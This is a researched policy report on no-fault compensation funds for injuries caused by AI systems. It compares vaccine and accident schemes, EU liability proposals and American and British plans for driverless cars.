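# No-fault compensation funds for harms caused by AI systems

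## What is a no-fault compensation fund, and how do existing ones work?

A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people from a common pool without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The money usually comes from a levy, a compulsory charge on the industry or activity behind the injuries, and the injured person normally applies to an office instead of suing. Such funds exist for vaccine injuries, for medical accidents and, in New Zealand, for nearly all accidents. Since 2017, legislators and legal scholars have proposed them for harm from robots, driverless cars, medical AI and AI systems in general, out of concern that a person hurt by an AI system may have a good claim in principle but no practical way to prove it in an ordinary lawsuit.

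### What the victim of an AI injury has to prove

Wendehorst (2022), in *AI liability in Europe*, gives the example of an autonomous lawnmower that severely injures the feet of a child playing in a garden. If a human gardener had driven over the child's feet, the family would have a simple claim in tort, the law that lets an injured person sue whoever is legally responsible. The gardener would plainly have been careless, and the gardener's employer might also have to pay. But the family cannot sue a machine, and many courts refuse to treat its owner like the employer of a careless worker. The family therefore has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for the injury.

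The family's most obvious claim is against the owner. Most legal systems would apply fault-based liability here, which requires proof that the defendant was careless or meant harm. The family would have to prove, for example, that the owner used the mower for a job it was not designed for, failed to keep an eye on it, or skipped its software updates, and that this failing caused the injury. They would have no case against an owner who followed all the instructions in the manual.

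They can also sue the manufacturer. Product liability is a form of strict liability, so the family need not prove carelessness. But there is still a defendant, and they must show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the accident. In an older mower, an engineer might find a cracked guard or a failed switch, but a mower that steers by a trained neural network may have no broken part. It failed to recognise a child once, and one failure does not establish that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

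It can also be unclear whom to sue. Wendehorst lists designers, manufacturers, data providers, deployers and their employees among those who may have contributed to the harm. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, argues that this spread of responsibility, together with the opacity of the systems, can defeat a claim even when the AI system clearly caused the injury. Expert witnesses may not be able to help, because researchers themselves do not fully understand how the most advanced systems work, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

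Wendehorst finds no such gap for driverless cars. In most of the EU, a vehicle's owner is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, liability insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer, whether a person or a computer was driving. Ball goes further and tentatively concludes that existing law suits both robots and driverless cars reasonably well. Since Wendehorst wrote, the EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that the defect or link is likely. This should make the mower case easier to win, although the family will still need a lawyer, an expert and a solvent defendant.

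Financial harm is a harder case. Wendehorst imagines a bank that refuses a loan because of a flawed credit-scoring system, forcing the customer to sell a business below its market price. Product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. The bank may also avoid liability if it bought the system from a recognised supplier and used it properly.

### Funds that fill gaps and funds that replace lawsuits

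People use the word "fund" for two different arrangements. One is a gap-filling fund, which pays only when the responsible party is unknown, uninsured or insolvent. Motor guarantee funds are the standard example. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced vehicles, and Britain has the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by a levy on motor insurers. A pedestrian hit by an uninsured driver claims from the Bureau, but must still show that the driver was legally responsible. The Bureau can then recover what it paid from the driver (a right of recourse). Tort law still applies, so "no-fault" is a loose description of such a fund.

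Victims use a replacement fund instead of suing, either because the law requires it or because they choose to. The oldest large example is workers' compensation. In most American states, an injured employee receives medical costs and part of their lost wages regardless of fault, and in exchange loses the right to sue the employer, a bar known as exclusive remedy. Employers' premiums usually depend on their own injury records (experience rating).

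In the case of the child in the garden, a gap-filling fund would help the family if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, but not if the manufacturer was solvent and the family could not prove a defect. Only a replacement fund removes the need to prove a defect, and it usually takes away some or all of the right to sue in return.

### The American vaccine programme

Tran's model for AI is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a replacement fund that grew out of a supply crisis. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) recounts that alarm about vaccine safety in the late 1970s and the 1980s, partly fuelled by sensational television programmes, led to a surge of lawsuits against doctors and vaccine makers. Some manufacturers left the market, and those that stayed raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which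 shielded the makers from most lawsuits and gave injured families another way to seek compensation.

The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. The tax has no experience rating, meaning every manufacturer pays the same rate regardless of its safety record.

A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the vaccine's manufacturer. Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, review the records, and Justice Department lawyers present the government's position. A special master, an officer of the US Court of Federal Claims who works much as a judge does, then rules first on whether the claimant is entitled to compensation and then on how much. The law allows at most eight special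 masters nationwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

Claimants do not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but the vaccine must still have caused the injury. To decide this, the programme uses the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, each with a period within which the first symptom must appear. Chronic arthritis, for instance, is listed only for vaccines that contain rubella, while shoulder injury is listed for 15 of the 16 types. If the claimant's injury and its timing match an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government has to prove otherwise.

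A claimant whose injury is not on the Vaccine Injury Table has to prove individually, on the balance of probabilities, that the vaccine caused it. The claimant must show a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. This burden is still much lighter than in a lawsuit, which would also require proof of the manufacturer's fault, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026).

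Successful claimants receive medical costs and lost earnings with no overall cap. Rizek (2025) explains in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000. The payment for a death is also $250,000, and the fund does not pay punitive damages. It pays the claimant's lawyer separately, usually even when the claim fails, provided the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

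People can still sue a vaccine manufacturer, but anyone seeking more than $1,000 must first file a petition with the programme. They must then see it through to judgment, or wait 240 days and withdraw it if there is still no decision. Claimants who accept the judgment give up the right to sue, while those who reject it may go to court. Even then, the Act rules out most claims over unavoidable side effects. In 2011 the Supreme Court interpreted this limit as barring every claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

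Some lawyers now treat the programme as a step towards suing. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, and one attorney had filed about 320 petitions and then withdrawn them to go to court. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that three claimants who had petitioned too late could not sue Merck.

How well has it worked? HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) gives these totals up to 1 August 2026:

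| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed since 1988 | 30,096 |
| Petitions decided | 26,670 |
| Compensated | 13,310 (50%) |
| Dismissed | 13,360 (50%) |
| Total paid, including lawyers' fees | about $5.6 billion |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years |

The overall split is even, but the success rate has risen sharply over time. KFF calculates that 28% of the petitions decided in fiscal years 2006 to 2015 succeeded, compared with 77% in the following ten years. The earlier rate is low partly because the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, mostly claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which it had found no credible evidence. Without those two years, the earlier rate was about 49%. Much of the later rise is probably due to the addition of shoulder injuries to the Table in 2017. These injuries are milder and cheaper to compensate, and the average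 award to a claimant in fiscal 2025 was roughly $138,000.

Few of these cases end in a ruling on whether the vaccine caused the injury. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA counts 11,050 that led to payment. The government conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506, and special masters or judges decided only 534. In a settlement, the government pays without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury. Settlements get money to people, but they also make the count of paid claims a poor measure of how many injuries vaccines cause.

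Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but government auditors found in 2014 that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half excluding autism cases. Petitions now take two to three years. Rizek, an official in the HRSA division that runs the programme, describes it as faster than other tort claims but gives no figures. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025, and annual filings had risen 62% in a decade while the number of special masters stayed at eight.

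The fund itself is financially sound, with a balance of $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025. In fiscal 2025 it took in $363 million and spent $314 million. Only $131 million of the income came from the vaccine tax, while $169 million was interest on the accumulated balance. A new fund charging a similar rate would start without that balance or the interest it earns.

Politics has been the main source of uncertainty in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, accused the programme of "inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", without giving evidence, and promised an overhaul. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service note that the statute lets a secretary add or delete injuries by regulation but does not expressly allow removing a vaccine. Changes must go through an advisory commission and public comment,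 and opponents can challenge them in court. In October 2026 Kennedy began a department-wide effort to document health problems after vaccination, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The Table still listed 14 injuries at that time. A bill in Congress, the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (Doggett, 2026), would revise the programme, including its provisions on special masters.

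### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has a much broader scheme. Since 1974 a public body, now the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered personal injury by accident for everyone in the country, whether at work, on the road, at home or on a sports field. An injured person sees a doctor, who lodges the claim, and neither has to identify a defendant or show that a product was defective.

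The Corporation pays for treatment and rehabilitation and, after the first week, 80% of lost earnings up to a ceiling. People with permanent impairments can receive a lump sum, but the Corporation makes no separate payment for pain and suffering. In return, the Accident Compensation Act bars anyone with cover from suing for compensatory damages. Courts can still award exemplary damages to punish outrageous conduct, but they rarely do.

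Levies and taxes fund the scheme. Employers and the self-employed pay a levy that varies with the risk of their industry and, for many firms, with their own claims record. Earners pay NZ$1.75 on every NZ$100 of income in the year from April 2026. Vehicle owners contribute through registration fees and a charge on petrol, and general taxation pays for cover for people without earnings. In the mid-2020s the Corporation accepted around two million claims a year, most of them minor, and spent over NZ$7 billion annually on claims in a country of about five million people.

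The Act does not cover purely financial loss, or most illness unless work or medical treatment caused it. It generally covers mental injury only when it results from a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or a sudden traumatic event at work.

New Zealand's scheme therefore already covers many physical injuries from AI systems. The child in the garden would be covered from the day of the accident, as would a pedestrian struck by a driverless car or a warehouse worker crushed by a robot. A patient injured because a hospital's diagnostic software failed could probably claim for a treatment injury, since the Act includes failures of equipment that health professionals use. Someone who became ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice at home would have a much weaker claim, because there was no accident and no treatment by a professional. A user who developed delusions through talking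 to a chatbot would normally get nothing, and neither would Wendehorst's bank customer.

People whose injuries the scheme does not cover can still sue, but they face the same problems of proof as claimants elsewhere. The manufacturer of the mower pays nothing towards the child's care. If it employs people in New Zealand, its levy reflects injuries to its workers and not to its customers, which bears on whether such schemes weaken the incentive to make safe products.

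### Four choices

Anyone designing a fund has to settle which injuries qualify, who pays, how much victims receive, and whether they may still sue.

Eligibility rules largely determine how many claimants a no-fault fund pays. A second American scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, is run by the same department and also pays without proof of fault. It covers vaccines and drugs for declared emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines. Of 8,004 claims decided by 1 June 2026, only 149 qualified, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). That is under 2%, compared with half in the older vaccine programme. The two groups of claims differ, and some claims were refused because medical records were missing, so the gap is not a precise measure of how generous each scheme is. But the emergency scheme also demands stronger proof of causation,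 has no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, pays no lawyers' fees and allows no appeal to a court. The department planned to propose a COVID-19 table in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. Such a table requires enough similar injuries, from a stable enough product, for scientists to establish which injuries the product usually causes.

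A fund can get its money from a charge on the product, as with the vaccine tax, or from a mix of levies on wages and vehicles and general taxation, as in New Zealand. The emergency scheme depends on the money Congress approves each year. A charge on a product requires a unit that can be easily counted, such as a dose of vaccine.

These schemes offer payments in exchange for limits on the right to sue. New Zealand bars nearly all lawsuits for compensation and in return provides very broad cover with modest benefits. The vaccine programme pays medical costs and lost earnings in full, caps payments for pain and suffering, and lets claimants sue in limited circumstances. The emergency scheme bars almost everyone from suing and rejects almost everyone who applies, so most of its claimants have no payment and nobody to sue.

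## What did the European Union consider, and why did it create no fund?

Between 2017 and 2024, European Union institutions considered several times whether to create a fund for injuries caused by robots and AI, nearly always meaning a gap-filling fund. The main proposal was for a fund to pay the victims of uninsured robots, which made sense only if the law required robots to be insured. The European Commission, which normally has the sole right to propose EU laws, put off compulsory insurance in 2022 and later withdrew the bill under which it would have reconsidered the question. None of the main EU texts sets out a replacement fund or a full argument against one.

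### Parliament's request in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on liability for robots. Parliament's summary gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Commission could refuse the request if it gave its reasons.

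The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) suggested a compulsory insurance scheme like the one for cars, but covering everyone in the chain who might be responsible for a robot (paragraph 57). It added that a fund could supplement the scheme "in cases where no insurance cover exists" (paragraph 58). The comparison with cars points to something like a motor guarantee fund, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) summarised the idea in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, describes the fund as covering cases where no liable party could be identified. That is wider than the resolution, which refers only to missing insurance.

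Paragraph 59 is more adventurous, but there Parliament only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possibilities. Besides compulsory insurance, they included:

- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance;
- either one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category;
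- either a one-off fee when a robot went on the market or regular contributions during its lifetime;
- a public register in which anyone could look up a robot's fund, its contributors and the limits on its liability for property damage;
- in the long run, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would themselves be responsible for the damage they caused.

The first of these came closest to a replacement fund, since contributors would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would probably have covered only property damage, because Parliament insisted elsewhere in the resolution that a future law should not restrict damages for other kinds of harm merely because a machine had caused the harm. A mower's manufacturer might therefore have had its liability capped for damage to a neighbour's fence, but not for injuries to a child's feet.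 Parliament described no claims procedure and did not say whether victims would have to prove a defect.

In clause 59(b), the European Parliament also asked the Commission to consider a fund that "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" for uninsured damage. The clause mentions no other purpose, apparently because members cut the second half of the sentence but kept the "not only". The full sentence is in a draft that Parliament's legal affairs committee considered in May 2016. Filling insurance gaps was to remain the fund's "primary goal", but the fund would also have held investments, donations and payments that a robot received for its services. Holding a robot's money in this way fits the idea of electronic personhood, because a robot that owes damages needs money to pay them.

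Parliament asked for much less in the annex, where it set out what the new law should contain. It wanted compulsory insurance, possibly taken out by the producer, and a fund for cases without insurance cover. It also wanted a register of advanced robots, but did not connect the register to the fund. Limited liability, the choice of fees and electronic personhood do not appear in the annex.

Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, objected on the day of the vote to blanket compulsory insurance for robot producers, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). The National Law Review reports that the Commission replied to Parliament in May 2017 with plans for product liability, product safety, research funding and the certification and insurance of autonomous cars. The Commission then asked a group of outside experts to study liability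 more closely.

### The Expert Group's two exceptions

In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose 16 members included Wendehorst, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. Its main answer to the problem of unpaid victims was stronger liability. The group recommended that anyone who operates a risky machine in a public place, such as a delivery robot, should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Producers should be liable for defects that appear after a sale if they still control the updates, and courts should ease or reverse the burden of proof where evidence is disproportionately hard to obtain.

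In Key Finding 33, the group thought compulsory insurance was more suitable the more frequent or severe the likely harm, and the less likely the operator was to be able to pay for it. But it warned against requiring insurance automatically. Insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they have no experience of its risks, and a requirement to insure would then keep the technology off the market. The group suggested that capping liability or letting operators provide some other financial guarantee might help.

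The group discussed funds last, in Key Finding 34, and gave them a modest role. They may protect people who have a valid claim under the liability rules but cannot get it paid. The group reasoned that new kinds of funds are unnecessary if those rules work properly, with two exceptions.

First, where insurance is compulsory, the group advised having a fund, modelled on the motor guarantee funds, for victims of unidentified or uninsured technology. A pedestrian knocked down by an untraceable delivery robot would claim from it.

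The other exception concerns hacking. If a criminal hacks the robot and steers it into the pedestrian, the victim may never find out whom to sue. The group thought it "may be advisable" to compensate people seriously injured by cybercrime in the same way as victims of violent crime, whether or not anyone was at fault. This is the only true no-fault scheme in the group's proposals, and it would apply only where the cybercrime was equivalent to a violent offence.

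Footnote 136, on the group's first exception, cites clause 59(b) of Parliament's resolution as support. Paragraph 58 would have been a better reference, since 59(b) calls for a fund that does more than fill gaps. The footnote acknowledges that Parliament had also raised broader ideas, and that the American law professors Abraham and Rabin had made a similar proposal for automated vehicles.

Some legal scholars thought the group had given funds too small a role. They argued that compulsory insurance can fail when a technology's risks are very high or hard to calculate, or when it has too few users to share the cost, and that a no-fault fund might then work better. Taxpayers could finance the fund where a fundamental right was at stake, such as with robotic devices for people with disabilities. Alternatively, it could run on private insurance that covers the victim directly, or be combined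 with a cap on liability. The scholars also expected a fund to reduce litigation over small claims, which victims otherwise tend to abandon because an expert costs more than they could win.

The criticism is fair but incomplete. The group itself had warned that insurers might refuse to cover new technologies, yet a cap or a financial guarantee does not help a victim who cannot prove a claim. But the critics argued for funds only briefly and did not work out who would qualify or how much a fund would pay.

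### Parliament chooses insurance in 2020

Parliament returned to the subject on 20 October 2020, this time with the full text of a regulation for the Commission to propose. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the legislative database Parltrack. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. The Commission would keep a list of the systems that counted as high-risk.

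For all other systems, a court would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator could prove otherwise. An autonomous mower not on the high-risk list would fall under this rule. Its owner could avoid liability by showing that they had chosen a suitable machine, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

Parliament also proposed that the operator compensate the victim if a hacker interfered with one of these lower-risk systems and could not be traced or could not pay. Operators would then have compensated many of the people for whom the Expert Group had considered a public scheme.

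Parliament had become more cautious about funds. In paragraph 25 it said that a publicly funded compensation mechanism at Union level "is not the right way to fill potential insurance gaps". It wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies instead. Parliament did not reject national funds, or funds that an industry pays for through a levy.

The proposed regulation encourages national funds in exceptional cases, partly because it limits what operators have to pay. It would cap an operator's strict liability, in total per incident, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If a high-risk robot injured ten people in one accident and each had losses of €500,000, the operator would owe €2 million instead of €5 million, and each victim would receive €200,000. The victims could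 still bring other claims, for example against the manufacturer under product liability law.

Recital 22 of the draft encourages member states to set up special compensation funds, for a limited period, to cover events in which losses greatly exceed the limits. It says the funds could also help people injured by a system that was not yet on the high-risk list and therefore not yet insured. But a recital explains a law without creating duties, and Parliament did not say who would pay into the funds.

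### Why the Commission postponed insurance

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one of which revised product liability rules. The other, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help victims who had to prove that someone had been careless. Under it, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. The proposal contained no strict liability, no duty to insure and no fund.

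The Commission had compared three options. The first would only have eased the burden of proof. The second would also have imposed strict liability on professional operators of certain highly autonomous systems that endanger the public, possibly with compulsory insurance and a right for victims to claim directly from the insurer. The Commission preferred the third, to ease the burden of proof immediately and decide about strict liability and insurance after a later review.

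The Commission waited largely for practical reasons. Few of the relevant products were on the market, there were hardly any injuries to study, and insurers said they needed more data to price the risk. In a public consultation, 54 of 86 business respondents opposed shifting the burden of proof to defendants, and the Commission gave this as one reason for proposing only limited presumptions. On strict liability, 59 of 84 business respondents opposed minimum EU rules, while 68 of 88 citizens wanted fully uniform ones.

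A compensation fund was neither one of the three options nor one of the two measures that the Commission discarded early. The first of those measures was strict liability for every AI system regardless of risk, and the second was common rules on the types of harm that victims could claim for. The Commission objected to both partly because they would treat victims of AI better than victims of other technologies. One could make the same objection to a fund reserved for AI injuries, but the Commission did not do so.

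The European Union had little reason to discuss a fund once it had postponed compulsory insurance. A motor guarantee fund works because most drivers are insured and can cover the few who are not. If insurance were optional for robot owners, a levy on robot policies would make the owners who bought insurance pay for all those who did not.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to Bertolini, Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the bill, wanted to continue, but in May the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year, so the planned review of strict liability and insurance never took place. The Expert Group had seen no need for new kinds of funds if its liability rules worked properly,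 but the EU has never adopted the strict liability for operators that was central to those rules.

### National funds under the new product liability rules

The other proposal did become law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). This revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so they will govern many injuries for years.

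The directive creates no fund, but Article 8(5) allows member states to help people injured by defective products who cannot obtain compensation because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, or because nobody can be held liable under the directive. Member states may use existing national compensation schemes for particular sectors or establish new ones. The schemes should preferably not rely on public revenue, so in practice they would probably be funded by a levy on industry.

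A national scheme under Article 8(5) could pay victims even when nobody is liable, which makes it broader than an ordinary guarantee fund. Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence the Expert Group had wanted to abolish. A scheme could compensate the victims in these cases. But Article 8(5) refers only to damage from defective products, so it does not clearly help a family that cannot prove a defect.

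A member state could create a no-fault scheme outside the directive. The directive does not affect social security or insurance schemes, and some countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. But a country probably cannot take away the right to sue, as New Zealand did, because Article 15 forbids national law to limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. A general fund that replaced lawsuits would therefore appear to need a change in EU law, at least for injuries from defective products.

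### Will victims still go unpaid?

The need for a fund depends largely on how well the new rules work. If the family of the child injured by the mower presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the mower was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. A mower that drives over a child's feet may well meet that test. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

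Bertolini expects little from these changes. Under the old directive few victims sued and fewer still won, and he thinks the new one leaves the underlying problem in place, because liability still depends on a defect. He doubts the disclosure rule will help much, because claimants first need some technical understanding to present a plausible case, and a manufacturer can respond with so many documents that finding the important ones is expensive. Another presumption applies when a product breaks mandatory safety rules, but Bertolini expects this to matter little, since manufacturers normally have to certify their products before selling them.

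He also points to losses that the directive does not cover. If a self-driving car malfunctions and hits a guard rail, the owner cannot claim for the car itself, which may be the most valuable thing damaged.

When a driver and an automated system share control of a car, a crash may be due to the driver, the car's software or a failed connection to other vehicles or the road network, and different liability rules apply to each. Working out the cause can cost more than an ordinary accident claim is worth. Bertolini predicts that victims will tend to sue the weakest defendant, such as the driver or owner, instead of the company best able to manage the risk.

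These predictions are reasonable, but no court has yet applied the new rules to an AI injury. The small number of judgments under the old directive is also weak evidence that victims went uncompensated, because some will have settled out of court or won under national law.

Even so, Bertolini does not recommend a fund. He compares four policies: withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, keeping it as proposed, adding a fault-based rule for high-risk systems, and making the operators of those systems strictly liable. He prefers strict liability, with a single operator that would pay the victim, insure against the cost and recover what it could from the other companies involved.

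## How would a fund for AI injuries work in practice?

Suppose a driverless car turning at a junction hits a cyclist and breaks her hip. The car's records show no malfunction, the cyclist did nothing obviously wrong, and the engineers cannot explain why the car failed to stop. In an ordinary lawsuit she might recover nothing, because she cannot prove a defect. Two American proposals would let her claim from a fund, and a British law of 2018 would make the car's insurer pay her, but no victim has yet received compensation under any of the three.

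### A fund paid for by manufacturers

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) offers the more detailed American plan, a replacement fund called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. Congress would create it nationwide, overriding state law, and a small federal agency would run it.

The cyclist would send her claim to the car owner's insurer, as she would after any crash. The insurer would pass the documents to the fund in return for a commission, and the fund would decide the claim and pay her through the insurer. American flood insurance works in much the same way. Private insurers handle the claims, and the federal government carries the risk.

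The claimant would have to show that her injury arose "out of the operation" of the car, but not that the car was defective. The test excludes some people who cause their own accidents, such as a cyclist who rides into the back of a car that is stopping properly, but Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare. An unexplained crash could lead to a dispute over whether a cyclist rode into the car's path. An administrative judge would settle it, on the documents alone where possible, with a limited right of appeal to a federal court.

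The fund would pay:

- all her medical costs, apart from small charges such as $25 a visit and up to about $1,000 of a hospital bill;
- lost earnings of up to $1 million, paid in instalments and adjusted for inflation;
- up to $500,000 for pain and suffering, on a fixed scale, but only for specified permanent or long-term injuries;
- up to $1 million to her heirs if she died.

If her hip healed completely, she would probably get nothing for the pain. The fund would not replace her bicycle either, and Abraham and Rabin would end her right to sue the manufacturer for it, since most people can insure their property. A well-paid cyclist with a lifelong disability could lose far more than $1 million in earnings. To help in such cases, car buyers could pay for extra cover, perhaps up to $10 million, for anyone their car injured. The cyclist's compensation would then depend partly on how much cover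 the car's buyer had chosen.

A levy on manufacturers of highly automated cars would finance the fund. At first, each manufacturer would pay according to its market share. Once there was enough data, its levy would depend on how often and how badly its cars injured people, a form of experience rating. Parts suppliers would not pay into the fund, but manufacturers could share the cost with them by contract.

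The fund would be the cyclist's exclusive remedy against the manufacturer, even if investigators later found that the brakes were defective. Abraham and Rabin reason that if lawsuits over defects were still allowed, lawyers would argue about whether the brakes or the software had caused the crash, and each side would choose whichever system suited it. They would still allow punitive damages where state law does, and claims against outsiders such as a hacker or a vandal who drops something from a bridge.

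The plan works badly for the cyclist if the car's owner was at fault, because it would not cover injuries caused by an owner who carelessly failed to install a software update or who modified the car. The fund would have to prove the owner's carelessness. If it did, the cyclist would then have to sue the owner. She might well win, because the fund would already have gathered the evidence, but she would wait longer for her money.

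Abraham and Rabin's system would start only when about a quarter of all registered vehicles could drive themselves without a person ready to take over, so it would not cover people injured before then. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, but they are a tiny share of the vehicles on the road. Abraham and Rabin think existing law can cope while human drivers still cause most accidents. It can for most accidents, but a cyclist hit by a driverless car has just as much trouble proving a defect when such accidents are rare.

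### A fund that the cyclist could refuse

*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) proposes a voluntary fund that could start as soon as driverless cars went on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, would run it. Victims would have to claim from the fund before they could sue, as they do under the vaccine programme.

The cyclist would send in a short statement and her medical records, with or without a lawyer, and the fund would offer her a sum. If she accepted, she would give up her right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer. She could still sue anyone else who had contributed to the crash, such as a builder who had blocked the cycle lane. If she refused, she could take the manufacturer to court.

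This right to refuse is most useful to people with strong evidence and large losses, and if many of them refused, manufacturers would still face the most expensive lawsuits. Our cyclist, who has no evidence of a defect, would gain little by refusing. The fund would pay the cyclist's financial losses. Pearl leaves compensation for pain and suffering to the fund's administrators, noting that the vaccine programme and the September 11 victims' fund both used a figure of $250,000.

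Manufacturers could also choose whether to join. In exchange for protection from lawsuits, those that joined would have to share safety data with the agency and make the changes it asked for, such as installing a security patch by a deadline. If a manufacturer had not joined, a cyclist hit by one of its cars could seek compensation only by suing.

A sales tax on each driverless car, split between buyer and seller, would finance the fund. Pearl estimates that the fund would pay out about $2 billion a year, though she describes this figure as extremely rough. Raising that much would require a tax of $270 per car if Americans bought 7.4 million driverless cars a year, or $800 if they bought 2.5 million.

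Pearl's arithmetic contains a mistake. She starts with 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year and assumes that automation would prevent 94% of them. That leaves 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, but she uses half those numbers. With the correct numbers, the annual cost is about $3.9 billion and the tax is about $530 or $1,580 per car. Her average cost of $7,000 per injury also leaves out the most serious and expensive 3% of cases. On the other hand, she counts crashes as if every car in the country were driverless, so claims in the early years would be much lower than even her original figure.

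A sales tax could also miss taxi companies that build and keep their own cars, because they may never sell one. *Navigating the future* (Totaro and Raso, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, proposes basing contributions on the miles that each manufacturer's cars drive. Taxi fleets would then be covered, and a company would pay more as its cars spent more time among cyclists.

Totaro and Raso would also exclude manufacturers that deliberately break safety standards or commit fraud. A cyclist hit by such a manufacturer's car would presumably have to sue, although the fraud might not come to light until years after the fund had paid her. Their proposal is only a sketch, and it leaves open whether a victim's own carelessness should reduce the payment, how to value pain and suffering, and how much the federal government should contribute.

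### Britain's insurer-first rule

Britain has chosen strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. To claim, the cyclist would have to prove that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless.

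An injured cyclist would receive the damages a court would normally award for her injuries, with no special cap, and the insurer would also pay for her bicycle. If she was partly to blame, the court would reduce the amount. Abraham and Rabin's test is cruder because a cyclist either qualifies or does not.

Under the Act, the insurer must pay the cyclist even if an insured person made prohibited changes to the car's software, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer can then recover the money from the person responsible, to the extent that the policy allows. The policy can also exclude that person's own injuries. Someone in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting it drive itself when they should not have.

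The rule works less well when a car has no insurance. If the owner is exempt from the duty to insure because it is a public body or the Crown, the owner must pay. If any other car is uninsured, the section does not make anybody liable.

Once the insurer has paid the cyclist, it can claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to her, such as the manufacturer. To succeed, it has to prove the defect or carelessness that she could not. It has a better chance than she does, because it can afford experts and may notice a pattern across many crashes. But if nobody can explain the accident, the claim will probably fail, and the insurer will pass the cost on to car owners through their premiums. In Abraham and Rabin's system, the manufacturer would bear that cost instead. Under the British Act, the cyclist can still sue the manufacturer, but she has little reason to.

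Goudkamp notes that this part of the Act has been in force in Great Britain since April 2021. It has had no practical effect because it applies only to vehicles on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, which was still empty in May 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) attributes the absence of a list largely to the lack of automated vehicles on British roads.

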